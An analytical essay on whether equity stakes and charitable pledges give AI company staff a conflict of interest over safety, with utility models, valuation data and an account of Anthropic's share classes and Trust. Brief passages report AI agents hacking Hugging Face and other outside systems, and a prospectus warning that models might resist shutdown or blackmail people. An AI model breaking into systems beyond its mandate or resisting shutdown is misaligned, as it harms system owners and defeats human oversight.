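Sceptics reply that none of this was dissent. When staff say their company's product might end the world, they are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Both companies were preparing to go public in September 2026, and critics told Axios that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the largest firms.

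*Follow the Power*, by amuse on X, a partisan newsletter, reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, pointed out that *The Wall Street Journal* had published its story on Coxon's resignation about 18 minutes before Coxon announced it. The timing suggests that Coxon or someone helping him had briefed the newspaper, but not that Anthropic had. Coxon also gave up his own reason to want a higher valuation when he left before his shares vested.

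What people say in private is evidence against the marketing theory. If the warnings were marketing, they should be stronger in public than in private, but Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and expressed fear to him privately. Axios' reporters said dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but the messages from Anthropic's group chat fit the same pattern.

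Hubinger's post would also be a strange advertisement, because he told prospective shareholders that the company had no plan for controlling what it hoped to build. Within days, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who disagree on most issues, had called for investigations into the technology. A company about to list might welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals, but it can't count on an alarmed Congress to write them.

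OpenAI then ruled out a listing in 2026, and Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reported that Altman cited concern about AI safety as the main reason. If the warnings were meant to help OpenAI's listing, they failed. Other sceptics told the *Journal* that both companies had financial reasons to wait and were using safety as an excuse. OpenAI's trouble raising money that autumn makes this plausible for OpenAI, but Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

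The digital rights group Fight for the Future argued in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (Common Dreams, 2026) that the danger could be real even if some warnings served the companies. An employee can sincerely fear a model and also profit when investors hear how capable it is.

The sceptics have a stronger case about leaders' proposals than about researchers' fears. Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for companies to accept such a plan, but it also means that we can learn little from their support about what they would give up for safety.

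## Do equity stakes give staff a reason to avoid catastrophe?

Employees with more equity in an AI company have a stronger financial reason to prevent failures that would cost the company money and that they would survive. But a catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. A larger stake doesn't give them a stronger reason to prevent that, because they wouldn't be alive to bear the financial loss.

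Suppose two colleagues at an AI company each have $11 million. One has all of it in cash, while the other has $1 million in cash and $10 million in the company's equity. If AI kills them both, each loses their life and everything they own, so the shareholder's equity gives her no extra reason to avoid dying. But if the company goes faster and nothing goes wrong, her shares might double in value while her colleague's cash stays the same, so her equity gives her a reason to hurry that he doesn't have.

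Being rich may make people more careful with their lives, because they have more to enjoy. Equity has made many AI employees rich, so it could have this effect on them. But the same amount of cash would too, without rewarding speed.

### How much risk would she accept?

A simple model shows how strong the pull towards speed could be. The shareholder has $1 million in savings and a stake that will be worth $10 million if her company goes slowly or $20 million if it goes fast. Going slowly is safe, but going fast kills her with probability p. Economists use the word utility for the value a person puts on an outcome. If u is her utility from being alive with a given amount of wealth, and death has a utility of zero, the highest risk she would accept is the p that makes the two choices equally good:

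(1 − p) × u($21 million) = u($11 million)

p = 1 − u($11 million) ÷ u($21 million)

The model also needs a level of wealth at which she would find life no better than death. The table sets it at $10,000.

| How she values money | Utility of wealth w | Highest risk of death she accepts for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | w − 10,000 | 48% |
| Logarithmic utility (relative risk aversion of 1) | ln(w ÷ 10,000) | 8.5% |
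| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 1 − 10,000 ÷ w | 0.04% |

Her colleague with $11 million in cash gains nothing from speed, so he would accept no extra risk in any of the three cases.

The answers differ so much because they assume different rates at which an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. With linear utility, an extra dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to a poor person. Nearly doubling an employee's wealth would then nearly double the value of her life, so she would accept almost an even chance of dying to get it. Hardly anyone values money for their own use in this way.

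With logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. It takes about ten doublings to get from $10,000 to $11 million, and going fast adds slightly less than one more doubling. An employee with this utility function would risk her life for that gain, but only if she had a fairly good chance of surviving.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much each time wealth doubles, and the utility money can provide has an upper limit. At $11 million she already has 99.91 per cent of that maximum, and at $21 million she would have 99.95 per cent. Even if going fast made her stake infinitely valuable, she would accept at most a 0.09 per cent risk of death.

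These results also depend on the $10,000 assumption. If she thought life with less than $100,000 was not worth living, the logarithmic answer would rise from 8.5 to 12 per cent and the last one from 0.04 to 0.4 per cent.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asked how much risk of extinction a whole society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

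yearly growth ≥ yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For an average American today, Jones puts that multiple at about six. Since 10 per cent is more than 1 per cent times six, it is worth starting. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should stop when the multiple reaches ten.

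With logarithmic utility, the multiple takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and society has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones called it surprising that people with these preferences would take "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone", according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. With a relative risk aversion of 2, people would stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the total risk run is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all, because 2 per cent times the starting multiple of six is 12 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent yearly growth.

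The 4 per cent in Jones's model is about a hundred times the 0.04 per cent in the table, even though both assume a relative risk aversion of 2. Most of the gap comes from the difference in wealth. The average American in Jones's model has reached six-sevenths of the maximum utility that money can provide, so more money is still worth some risk. The employee with $11 million has almost reached the maximum and has little left to gain. Jones likewise argues that rich people in general should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher living standards.

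If a relative risk aversion of 2 or more is realistic, AI staff with large fortunes should be among the people least willing to accept a known risk of death for more money. Nobody has measured these employees' risk aversion. Jones notes that economists mostly use values above 1, partly because a value of 1 (logarithmic utility) implies that infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing.

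Drake Thomas's offer to burn his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival fits the higher value, a relative risk aversion of 2. At that value, the employee in the example would give up her whole $10 million stake to raise her chance of survival from 90 to 90.8 per cent. With logarithmic utility, she wouldn't give it up even to raise her chance from 90 to 100 per cent.

A cautious employee acts on the risk she perceives, so equity is more dangerous when it leads her to underestimate that risk than when it rewards her for accepting it. If she has a relative risk aversion of 2 and knows that going fast adds a 1 per cent risk of death, no amount of equity will persuade her to support it. But if motivated reasoning leads her to believe that the extra risk is 0.01 per cent, she will favour speed and think she is being careful.

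### What changes when she sells

Selling shares weakens the incentive to go fast. Suppose she sells half of her stake for $5 million before the company chooses its pace. Ignoring tax, she now has $6 million in cash and shares worth $5 million if the company goes slowly or $10 million if it goes fast. Her total wealth is still $11 million if it goes slowly, but $16 million instead of $21 million if it goes fast. The highest risk she accepts falls from 8.5 to 5.1 per cent with logarithmic utility, and from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent with a relative risk aversion of 2. It falls to zero in both cases if she sells everything.

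Cash matters less for people whose remaining stake is enormous. If an Anthropic founder had $280 million from the listing and $20 billion in shares, and going fast would double the value of the shares, a founder with logarithmic utility would accept a 4.5 per cent risk of death. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the founder would accept a risk of only about one in four million. So the prospect of a larger fortune could be a real temptation or almost irrelevant, depending on the founder's risk aversion, which outsiders can't observe. These figures also leave out power and prestige, which a founder may still want more of when another billion dollars no longer matters.

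### Other lives, longer lives and rivals

With logarithmic utility, the employee would accept a risk of 8.5 per cent if she cared only about her own death. If she also valued the lives of ten other people, each as much as her own, and they gained nothing from her shares, she would accept only 0.8 per cent. The figure falls further as she counts more people, because they all face the danger but get none of the money.

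Jones's simplest model doesn't have this contrast, because everyone shares in the growth. A commenter in the forum thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that the paper "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" because it leaves out the real arguments against extinction. Jones acknowledges part of the problem. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but notes that many people would consider the first much worse.

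Faster progress might also save lives, which gives even an unselfish employee a reason to hurry. In a second model, Jones supposes that adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, that rises to 29 per cent, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. An employee who expects AI to cure cancer may therefore have a stronger reason to hurry than her shares could give her, and she would have it even if she were paid only in cash. But Jones compares having AI with never having it. A slowdown would only delay the cures, so avoiding one would justify much less risk than 29 per cent.

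The model also assumes that she chooses the company's speed. In practice she can only speak up, which in the earlier example raised the chance of a pause by one in 10,000 and carried a 1 per cent risk of dismissal. Suppose she believes that going fast adds ten percentage points to her risk of dying, and that dismissal would cost her a fifth of her stake. With logarithmic utility, her expected loss from dismissal is about 160 times her expected gain in safety, so if she thinks only of herself she will keep quiet, even though she would like the company to slow down. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the expected gain is about ten times the expected loss, so she speaks up.

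Her beliefs about rivals can also change her answer. Suppose she thinks a race between AI companies adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If her company could remove all of that added risk by slowing down, she would want it to, even with logarithmic utility. But if she thinks a rival would create most of the danger anyway, she may expect her company's slowdown to reduce the risk by only two points, which is too little to make up for the lost gain on her shares. An agreement that also stopped the rivals would remove all 20 points, so she could sensibly support a coordinated slowdown and oppose a unilateral one.

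What AI staff have said publicly also fits that pattern, though people with no shares can hold the same view. Some employees believe that going faster lowers the risk because their company is safer than its rivals. The wish to survive and the wish to get richer then both give them a reason to go faster, and it is hard even for them to know which one persuaded them.

### Incidents and limited liability

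Equity does give staff a financial reason to avoid incidents they would survive. A company whose model causes serious harm may have to pay damages, lose customers or face strict new rules, all of which reduce the value of its shares. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An employee with $10 million in shares has more to lose from such incidents than a colleague who holds cash instead. Selling her shares would reduce her incentive to take part in a dangerous race, but it would also reduce this incentive to be cautious.

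Limited liability further weakens the reason equity gives staff to avoid catastrophe. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, even if the company causes more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But even if a court took everything the company owned, the shareholders' expected loss would be only 1 per cent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. If the release would otherwise add $20 billion to the company's value, shareholders could expect to gain from it while other people bore most of the expected damage.

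Insurance could narrow that gap, since an insurer would charge more for dangerous releases and might insist on precautions. But Anthropic told prospective investors that it might not be able to buy enough. A catastrophic incident might cost more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims or governments would then have to pay the rest.

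Limited liability doesn't shield owners from the cost of an incident the company can afford, so they could bear all of it. The direct costs have been tiny so far. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computer-chip time working out what the agents had done. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated the cost at $4 million to $15 million, which is less than 0.002 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. If that were spread evenly over all the shares, an employee with $10 million of equity would lose at most $176. OpenAI was also slowing its research to improve security, according to one of its security engineers, and this delay may have cost much more.

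### Did valuations fall after the summer hacks?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, and Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into outside systems in three unrelated cases. If investors had thought such incidents were very damaging, both companies' valuations should have dropped. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so the evidence on their valuations comes from private share sales and estimates based on them.

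OpenAI's August share sale doesn't show how investors viewed the hack, because it reused the price from the March funding round, four months before the hack happened. Smalera (2026), writing for the trading platform Augment, pointed out that OpenAI had set the terms and was the only bidder. A price negotiated by outside investors in August would have given some evidence of their view.

Forge's estimates are slightly more useful, because they also draw on trades and offers between outsiders. Forge valued OpenAI at about $909 billion on 8 June, according to the technology site OraCore, and at $894 billion, 1.6 per cent less, on 4 August, according to Forge's *July highlights*. Other prices moved in both directions. Forge's *$100B is the new $10B as late-stage value creation accelerates* (2026) reports that its index of private companies rose by 9.3 per cent in July, mostly because of very large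 gains at a few of them. But the median trade in private shares was priced 7 per cent below the last funding round, after matching it in June, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq's largest companies fell by 6.6 per cent. So nobody can tell whether the hack caused OpenAI's small decline.

The estimates may also be too crude to show a real effect. Forge warns that its prices can be based on very few trades, and its August figure for Anthropic, $965 billion, was the same as the valuation from that May's funding round. In July, Anthropic was trading elsewhere at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *OpenAI has seen a resurgence of interest in secondary markets*. With estimates more than $200 billion apart, a fall of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed.

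Demand for shares in Anthropic and OpenAI did not collapse after the hacks. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* that in early September buyers still had to spend at least $25 million to invest in Anthropic and about $1 million to invest in OpenAI. Anthropic's listing price in November was 41 per cent above what investors had paid in May. It might have been even higher without the hacks, but nobody can observe what it would have been.

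Shares in another AI developer, SpaceX, which owns xAI, did fall by 37 per cent that July, but for other reasons. Forge cites reports that attributed the fall to, among other things, doubts about SpaceX's valuation and the approaching date when insiders could sell their shares. By November, investors in AI were worried about whether the huge spending on data centres would pay off, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

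An incident can even advertise how capable a model is. Holmes, Drew and Efrati, in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*, noted that OpenAI's disclosure could easily be seen as a boast about its model's capabilities. Investors may also have stayed calm because nobody died, or because both companies paused some of their work afterwards. The summer's events therefore don't show how the market would respond to an incident with many victims, but they suggest that staff who watched their companies' valuations had little financial reason to become more careful.

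### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its public prospectus to risks, whereas SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused or weaponised them or let them act with great autonomy. It also warned that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that the company cited the recent hacks as an example of what autonomous models can do.

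The number of pages is weak evidence of candour. US law requires companies to disclose their risks, and a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated controlling AI as a routine problem.

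Most of the warnings also concern harm to the business. Anthropic wrote that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's prospects, even if its own models weren't involved. This gives its staff a financial reason to want rivals to be careful, and perhaps to support rules that bind all AI companies.

Anthropic gave investors two messages about speed that are hard to reconcile. It warned that AI that helps build its own successors could advance faster than the company can test it and make it safe. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also claimed it would lose to its rivals if it didn't develop such AI. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

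Investors had a commercial reason to worry about AI, apart from the threat to humanity. Trevor Noren, an analyst, said the more immediate question was whether "model misbehavior" would stop AI companies from growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors still bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed.

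That price doesn't mean they thought extinction was unlikely. thezvi remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone, and the same is true of cash. An investor who fears extinction can't protect herself by buying something else, so she has little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares in particular. A company decision that raises the risk of extinction therefore needn't lower the value of employees' shares, unless investors think it also makes incidents, lawsuits or regulation more likely.

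## Does pledging equity to charity remove the conflict of interest?

Hurriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their equity to charity under a scheme in which the company adds shares of its own. The seven founders have promised to give away most of their equity. An employee who pledges shares has less to gain personally from a higher share price, but she still wants the shares to be worth a lot when the charity sells them. The company's contribution also gives her many more shares to care about.

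### The donation match

According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, on up to half of their equity. For newer employees, it adds one share for each share pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity.

Suppose an early employee has 100,000 vested shares and pledges half of them. The company adds 150,000, so charity will get 200,000. The table shows what happens if the share price then doubles from the $83 listing price.

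| | Value at $83 | Value at $166 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her shares if she pledges nothing | $8.3 million | $16.6 million | $8.3 million |
| Her shares if she pledges half | $4.15 million | $8.3 million | $4.15 million |
| Charity's shares if she pledges half | $16.6 million | $33.2 million | $16.6 million |

Her pledge halves her gain from the doubling, but charity gains twice what she would have gained by keeping everything. A newer employee with the same holding who pledges a quarter of it would gain $6.2 million, and charity would gain $4.15 million.

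Anthropic told investors it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. That is 2.3 matching shares per pledged share, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares came from people who get the three-to-one match.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people. UA.News reports that its stake may grow by two percentage points when the share price passes $124.50, 50 per cent above the listing price. The fund's present shares would be worth $105 billion at $124, while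 a 7 per cent stake would be worth about $148 billion at $125. The price came within 3 per cent of the threshold on 3 December, so a further rise of a few dollars could matter far more to anyone who cares about the fund's work than earlier rises of the same size.

### Who could go back on a pledge?

At least one Anthropic employee has described their pledge as legally binding. Staff can also transfer shares to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. Donors can't take the money back, but they can recommend how it is spent. UA.News cautions that the total donated still depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments, and that money in these funds may take a long time to reach people who need it.

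The founders' pledges are not binding. In the filing, they cover 80 per cent of the founders' Anthropic equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, though some reports describe them as covering 80 per cent of the founders' wealth. At the listing price, the pledges are worth about $111 billion. That is nearly half of the roughly $250 billion total, which also includes the Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the match.

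An OpenAI employee can sell shares in a tender offer and donate the cash, after which neither she nor the charity has a stake in the price of those shares. An Anthropic employee who has pledged shares but not yet handed them over keeps an interest in the price until the charity sells them, possibly years later. An employee who helps others plan their giving believed that many had spent the proceeds of earlier sales on exercising more options, hoping to give away more later, which would have increased their interest in the share price.

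### Pledging can strengthen the interest in a high price

Whether a pledge weakens an employee's interest in the share price depends on how much she values the causes. Let w be the value she puts on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar of her own. Before pledging, she cares about the price as much as 100,000 shares of her own would make her. After pledging half with a three-to-one match, she cares as much as if she owned

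50,000 + 200,000w shares.

Pledging leaves her with less interest in the share price than an owner of 100,000 shares only if w, the value she places on a dollar for charity relative to a dollar of her own, is below 0.25. But in that case she has no reason to pledge for the sake of the causes, because she would value the benefit to them less than the 50,000 shares she gave up. If she pledges because she values charity at 50 cents on the dollar, she has as much interest in the price as an owner of 150,000 shares. With the one-to-one match, the threshold is 0.5 and the same reasoning applies.

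People also pledge for other reasons, such as tax relief or pressure from colleagues. Someone who pledges to fit in and cares little about the causes has a weaker interest in the share price afterward, so a pledge is most effective as a safeguard for donors like this.

The calculation assumes that every dollar she keeps is equally valuable to her. If her utility is instead logarithmic, so that each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of utility, the pledge reduces her personal temptation even less. If she has no other savings, a doubling of the share price doubles her wealth whether she keeps 50,000 shares or 100,000, so giving half away doesn't reduce the temptation at all.

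The founders' pledges have the same problem. Even a pledge as generous as 80 per cent hardly changes what a founder personally has to gain from going faster. In the earlier model, a founder with logarithmic utility, $280 million in cash and $20 billion in shares would accept a 4.5 per cent risk of death to double the value of the shares. If that founder gave away 80 per cent of the shares and ignored the charities' gains, the figure would be 4.8 per cent. The accepted risk rises slightly because a less wealthy founder has less to lose by dying, while doubling the remaining $4 billion adds almost as much utility as doubling the original $20 billion. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the accepted risk would still be tiny, about one in 900,000.

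### Wanting money for good causes

An employee who wants money for charity has to weigh the good it could do against the danger of a catastrophe, because the people who might be harmed are among those she wants to help. A selfish employee can leave other people out of the calculation.

Suppose again that speaking out raises the chance of a pause by one in 10,000 and that a pause would cut the valuation by 30 per cent. Her dissent would cost the whole $250 billion an expected

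$250 billion × 0.30 × 0.0001 = $7.5 million.

Her own pledge, with its match, accounts for only about $500 of that. Anthropic employees have made this argument in public discussion of whether staff should accept equity. One employee, who had pledged half of their equity, pointed out that colleagues wanted to fund much the same causes, so the colleagues' pledges already gave the employee nearly all of their charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If so, a donor who refused equity would lose her personal interest but keep almost all of her charitable interest.

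The $7.5 million is also 50,000 times the $150 that the employee with $5 million in equity would lose by speaking out. If charities can save a life for $5,000, which is optimistic for gifts this large, the money would save 1,500 people. With a one-in-10,000 chance of bringing about a pause that made human extinction 0.2 percentage points less likely, her dissent would save slightly more, an expected 1,600 of the world's 8 billion people. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, so he would only have to believe that a pause removed a fiftieth of that risk for dissent to save more lives than the money. An altruist who takes extinction seriously should therefore usually speak up, even if charity loses a lot of money.

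The calculation changes if the donations would reduce the danger. UA.News reports that much of the money will probably go to organisations associated with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time it has. A donor could reason that Anthropic should keep going now because its success will pay for the research that makes AI safe later. That argument is reasonable if the research arrives in time, but it is also convenient, because it lets her support the faster plan and feel that she is protecting everyone.

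Motivated reasoning doesn't require selfishness. In the experiments on conflicts of interest, the volunteers who played auditors had no shares, and taking a side was enough to bias them. A donor may find it even harder to suspect herself of bias, since she gets nothing from the conclusion she favours. The employee who had pledged half of their equity thought the money had very little influence on their judgement compared with friends, workplace and a secure, prestigious job. They may well be right, but then a pledge can't do much good, because it leaves those other influences in place.

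Critics in the same discussion wanted people who judge whether models are safe to hold no equity. A new recruit with that kind of influence decided to accept equity for the time being. The recruit considered what the money could do for charity, but also family, security and the freedom to fund future projects, and was prepared to give the equity up later if the conflict became serious. So a person can hold equity for both charitable and personal reasons, and the charitable reasons make the equity harder to refuse.

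### Employees, founders and the Trust

Pledging shares also appears to give Anthropic's employees votes. The company has five classes of stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to profit.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
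| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees get Class E shares with votes "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these as specified protections. thezvi writes that the votes are "almost entirely proportional to shares pledged to charity by employees", and that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

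The Trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. It chooses four of the seven directors. The founders normally decide who gets the other three seats through their Class F share, because no combination of public shareholders can outvote it. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit notes, and it doesn't run the company or set its strategy. It can choose directors who might do those things, and remove them if they don't.

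The founders vote their Class F share as a group. Any four of the seven can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. New share issues don't dilute it. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, the share begins to expire, and a 450-day transition follows.

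The Straits Times reported that a founder can lose their place in the group for selling too many shares. The limit allows them to part with 98 per cent, so a founder could honour the 80 per cent pledge in full and still help direct the controlling vote. The founders can therefore give the money away and keep their influence over how fast the company goes.

Before the listing, critics worried that investors could overturn Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a body of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, explained that the company's rules also contained "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The blog post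 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. On thezvi's reading of the new structure, the power to overrule the trustees now belongs to the founders and staff, many of whom are also large shareholders.

### Would pledgers vote for caution?

Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release. They choose directors who agree, and the board votes four to three to hold it back. If the founders wanted to release it, their 50.1 per cent wouldn't be enough to replace the Trust's four directors. They would need the employees' help to overrule the Trust, and the employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most shares.

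In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no votes but forced out most of the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do the same, whatever the filing allows them to vote on. Class E gives them a way to take part in such a dispute without wrecking the company, and the need to win their votes could also stop the founders from acting alone. Much would depend on whether the trustees could explain the danger to staff, unlike OpenAI's board, which failed to explain why it dismissed Altman.

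Pledgers may well be more cautious than other shareholders. They have shown that they care about something besides their own wealth. Early employees can also pledge a larger proportion of their equity, and many joined because they feared a catastrophe. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff are generally more worried, giving votes in proportion to pledges would give worried people more power.

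But the people who hold these votes also have the largest charitable interest in a high share price. In the example, holding back the model might cut the valuation by 30 per cent and cost their causes $75 billion. The founders could sincerely argue that this money would do more good than the delay. Employees who had spent years planning how to give it away would be receptive, and most of them would also have large holdings of their own.

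People with more shares also get more votes, whatever they think about risk. A $1 million stock grant came to about 178,000 shares at the price investors paid in March 2025, but only about 15,600 at $64 a share in the summer of 2026. If two employees with these grants each pledge a quarter, the earlier recruit will have more than 11 times as many votes from that grant once both have vested. The votes may also give people who want influence a reason to pledge, which would make a large pledge a less reliable sign of generosity.

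The trustees are the only group in this arrangement that Anthropic has deliberately kept free of a personal stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls them "financially disinterested", but they could still care about what the company's wealth could do for others. Lichtenberg reports that the chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good for each dollar. Someone with that experience knows better than most how many lives $75 billion could save, and would have to weigh those lives against a danger that is much harder to measure.

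## Which funders, advisers and officials hold stakes in AI companies?

Anthropic's trustees aren't allowed to own its shares, but most of the people who pay for AI safety research or advise on it are free to invest in AI companies. Some of the field's largest donors put money into Anthropic in its first two years. US officials have to disclose what they own and stay out of decisions that affect it, unless the government gives them a waiver. Investment records and disclosure forms can show that someone has a stake but not that it changed a decision, and nobody has proved that it did in any of the best-known cases.

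### The donors who invested early

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser the couple co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and in 2025 the couple moved $500 million of their stake into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. If the $500 million figure used the September 2025 share price, those shares would have been worth about $2.9 billion at the $83 listing price.

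The size of their whole stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki puts it at 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of Anthropic but gives no source. It also values the company at $595 billion in early 2026, when investors were paying a price that implied $380 billion. Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from the shares he transferred but, like an employee who has pledged shares to charity, he still has a reason to want a high price, because it would mean more money for charity.

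Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he is a major donor to groups that study AI risk. Anthropic didn't publish how much each investor contributed, so outsiders can't work out what he owns. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company was also proliferation. That March he signed an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. This is some evidence that his stake hadn't kept him from speaking out, though the pause would have applied to Anthropic's rivals too.

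The largest of these early stakes belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also financing AI safety work. When FTX collapsed that November, its charitable fund stopped paying, and the bankruptcy estate later clawed back some grants. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million, but that was only the first of two sales in 2024, which together raised about $1.34 billion for FTX's creditors. The buyers paid $30 a share, or $3 after Anthropic's later ten-for-one split. The same shares would have been worth about $37 billion at the listing, almost twice the stake of any Anthropic founder.

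### Safety groups that live on AI wealth

Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research, a safety group, $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the Hugging Face hack. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

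Most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI, so the safety groups Coefficient funds already depended partly on an AI company's share price. Hardly any of these groups exist specifically to check on Meta. Anthropic's staff are about to become large donors too, but several of the groups they favour evaluate Anthropic's models or policies.

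Safety research is a small field, so a small share of the new money could dominate its funding. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that Coefficient's predecessor spent about $64 million on AI safety in 2024. Anthropic's founders, staff and fund have set aside roughly $250 billion for charity. If a tenth of that were given away each year, and 1 per cent of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $250 million a year from this source, about four times the 2024 estimate. The forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it.

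The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer who owns no shares can still rely on donations from people who do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported.

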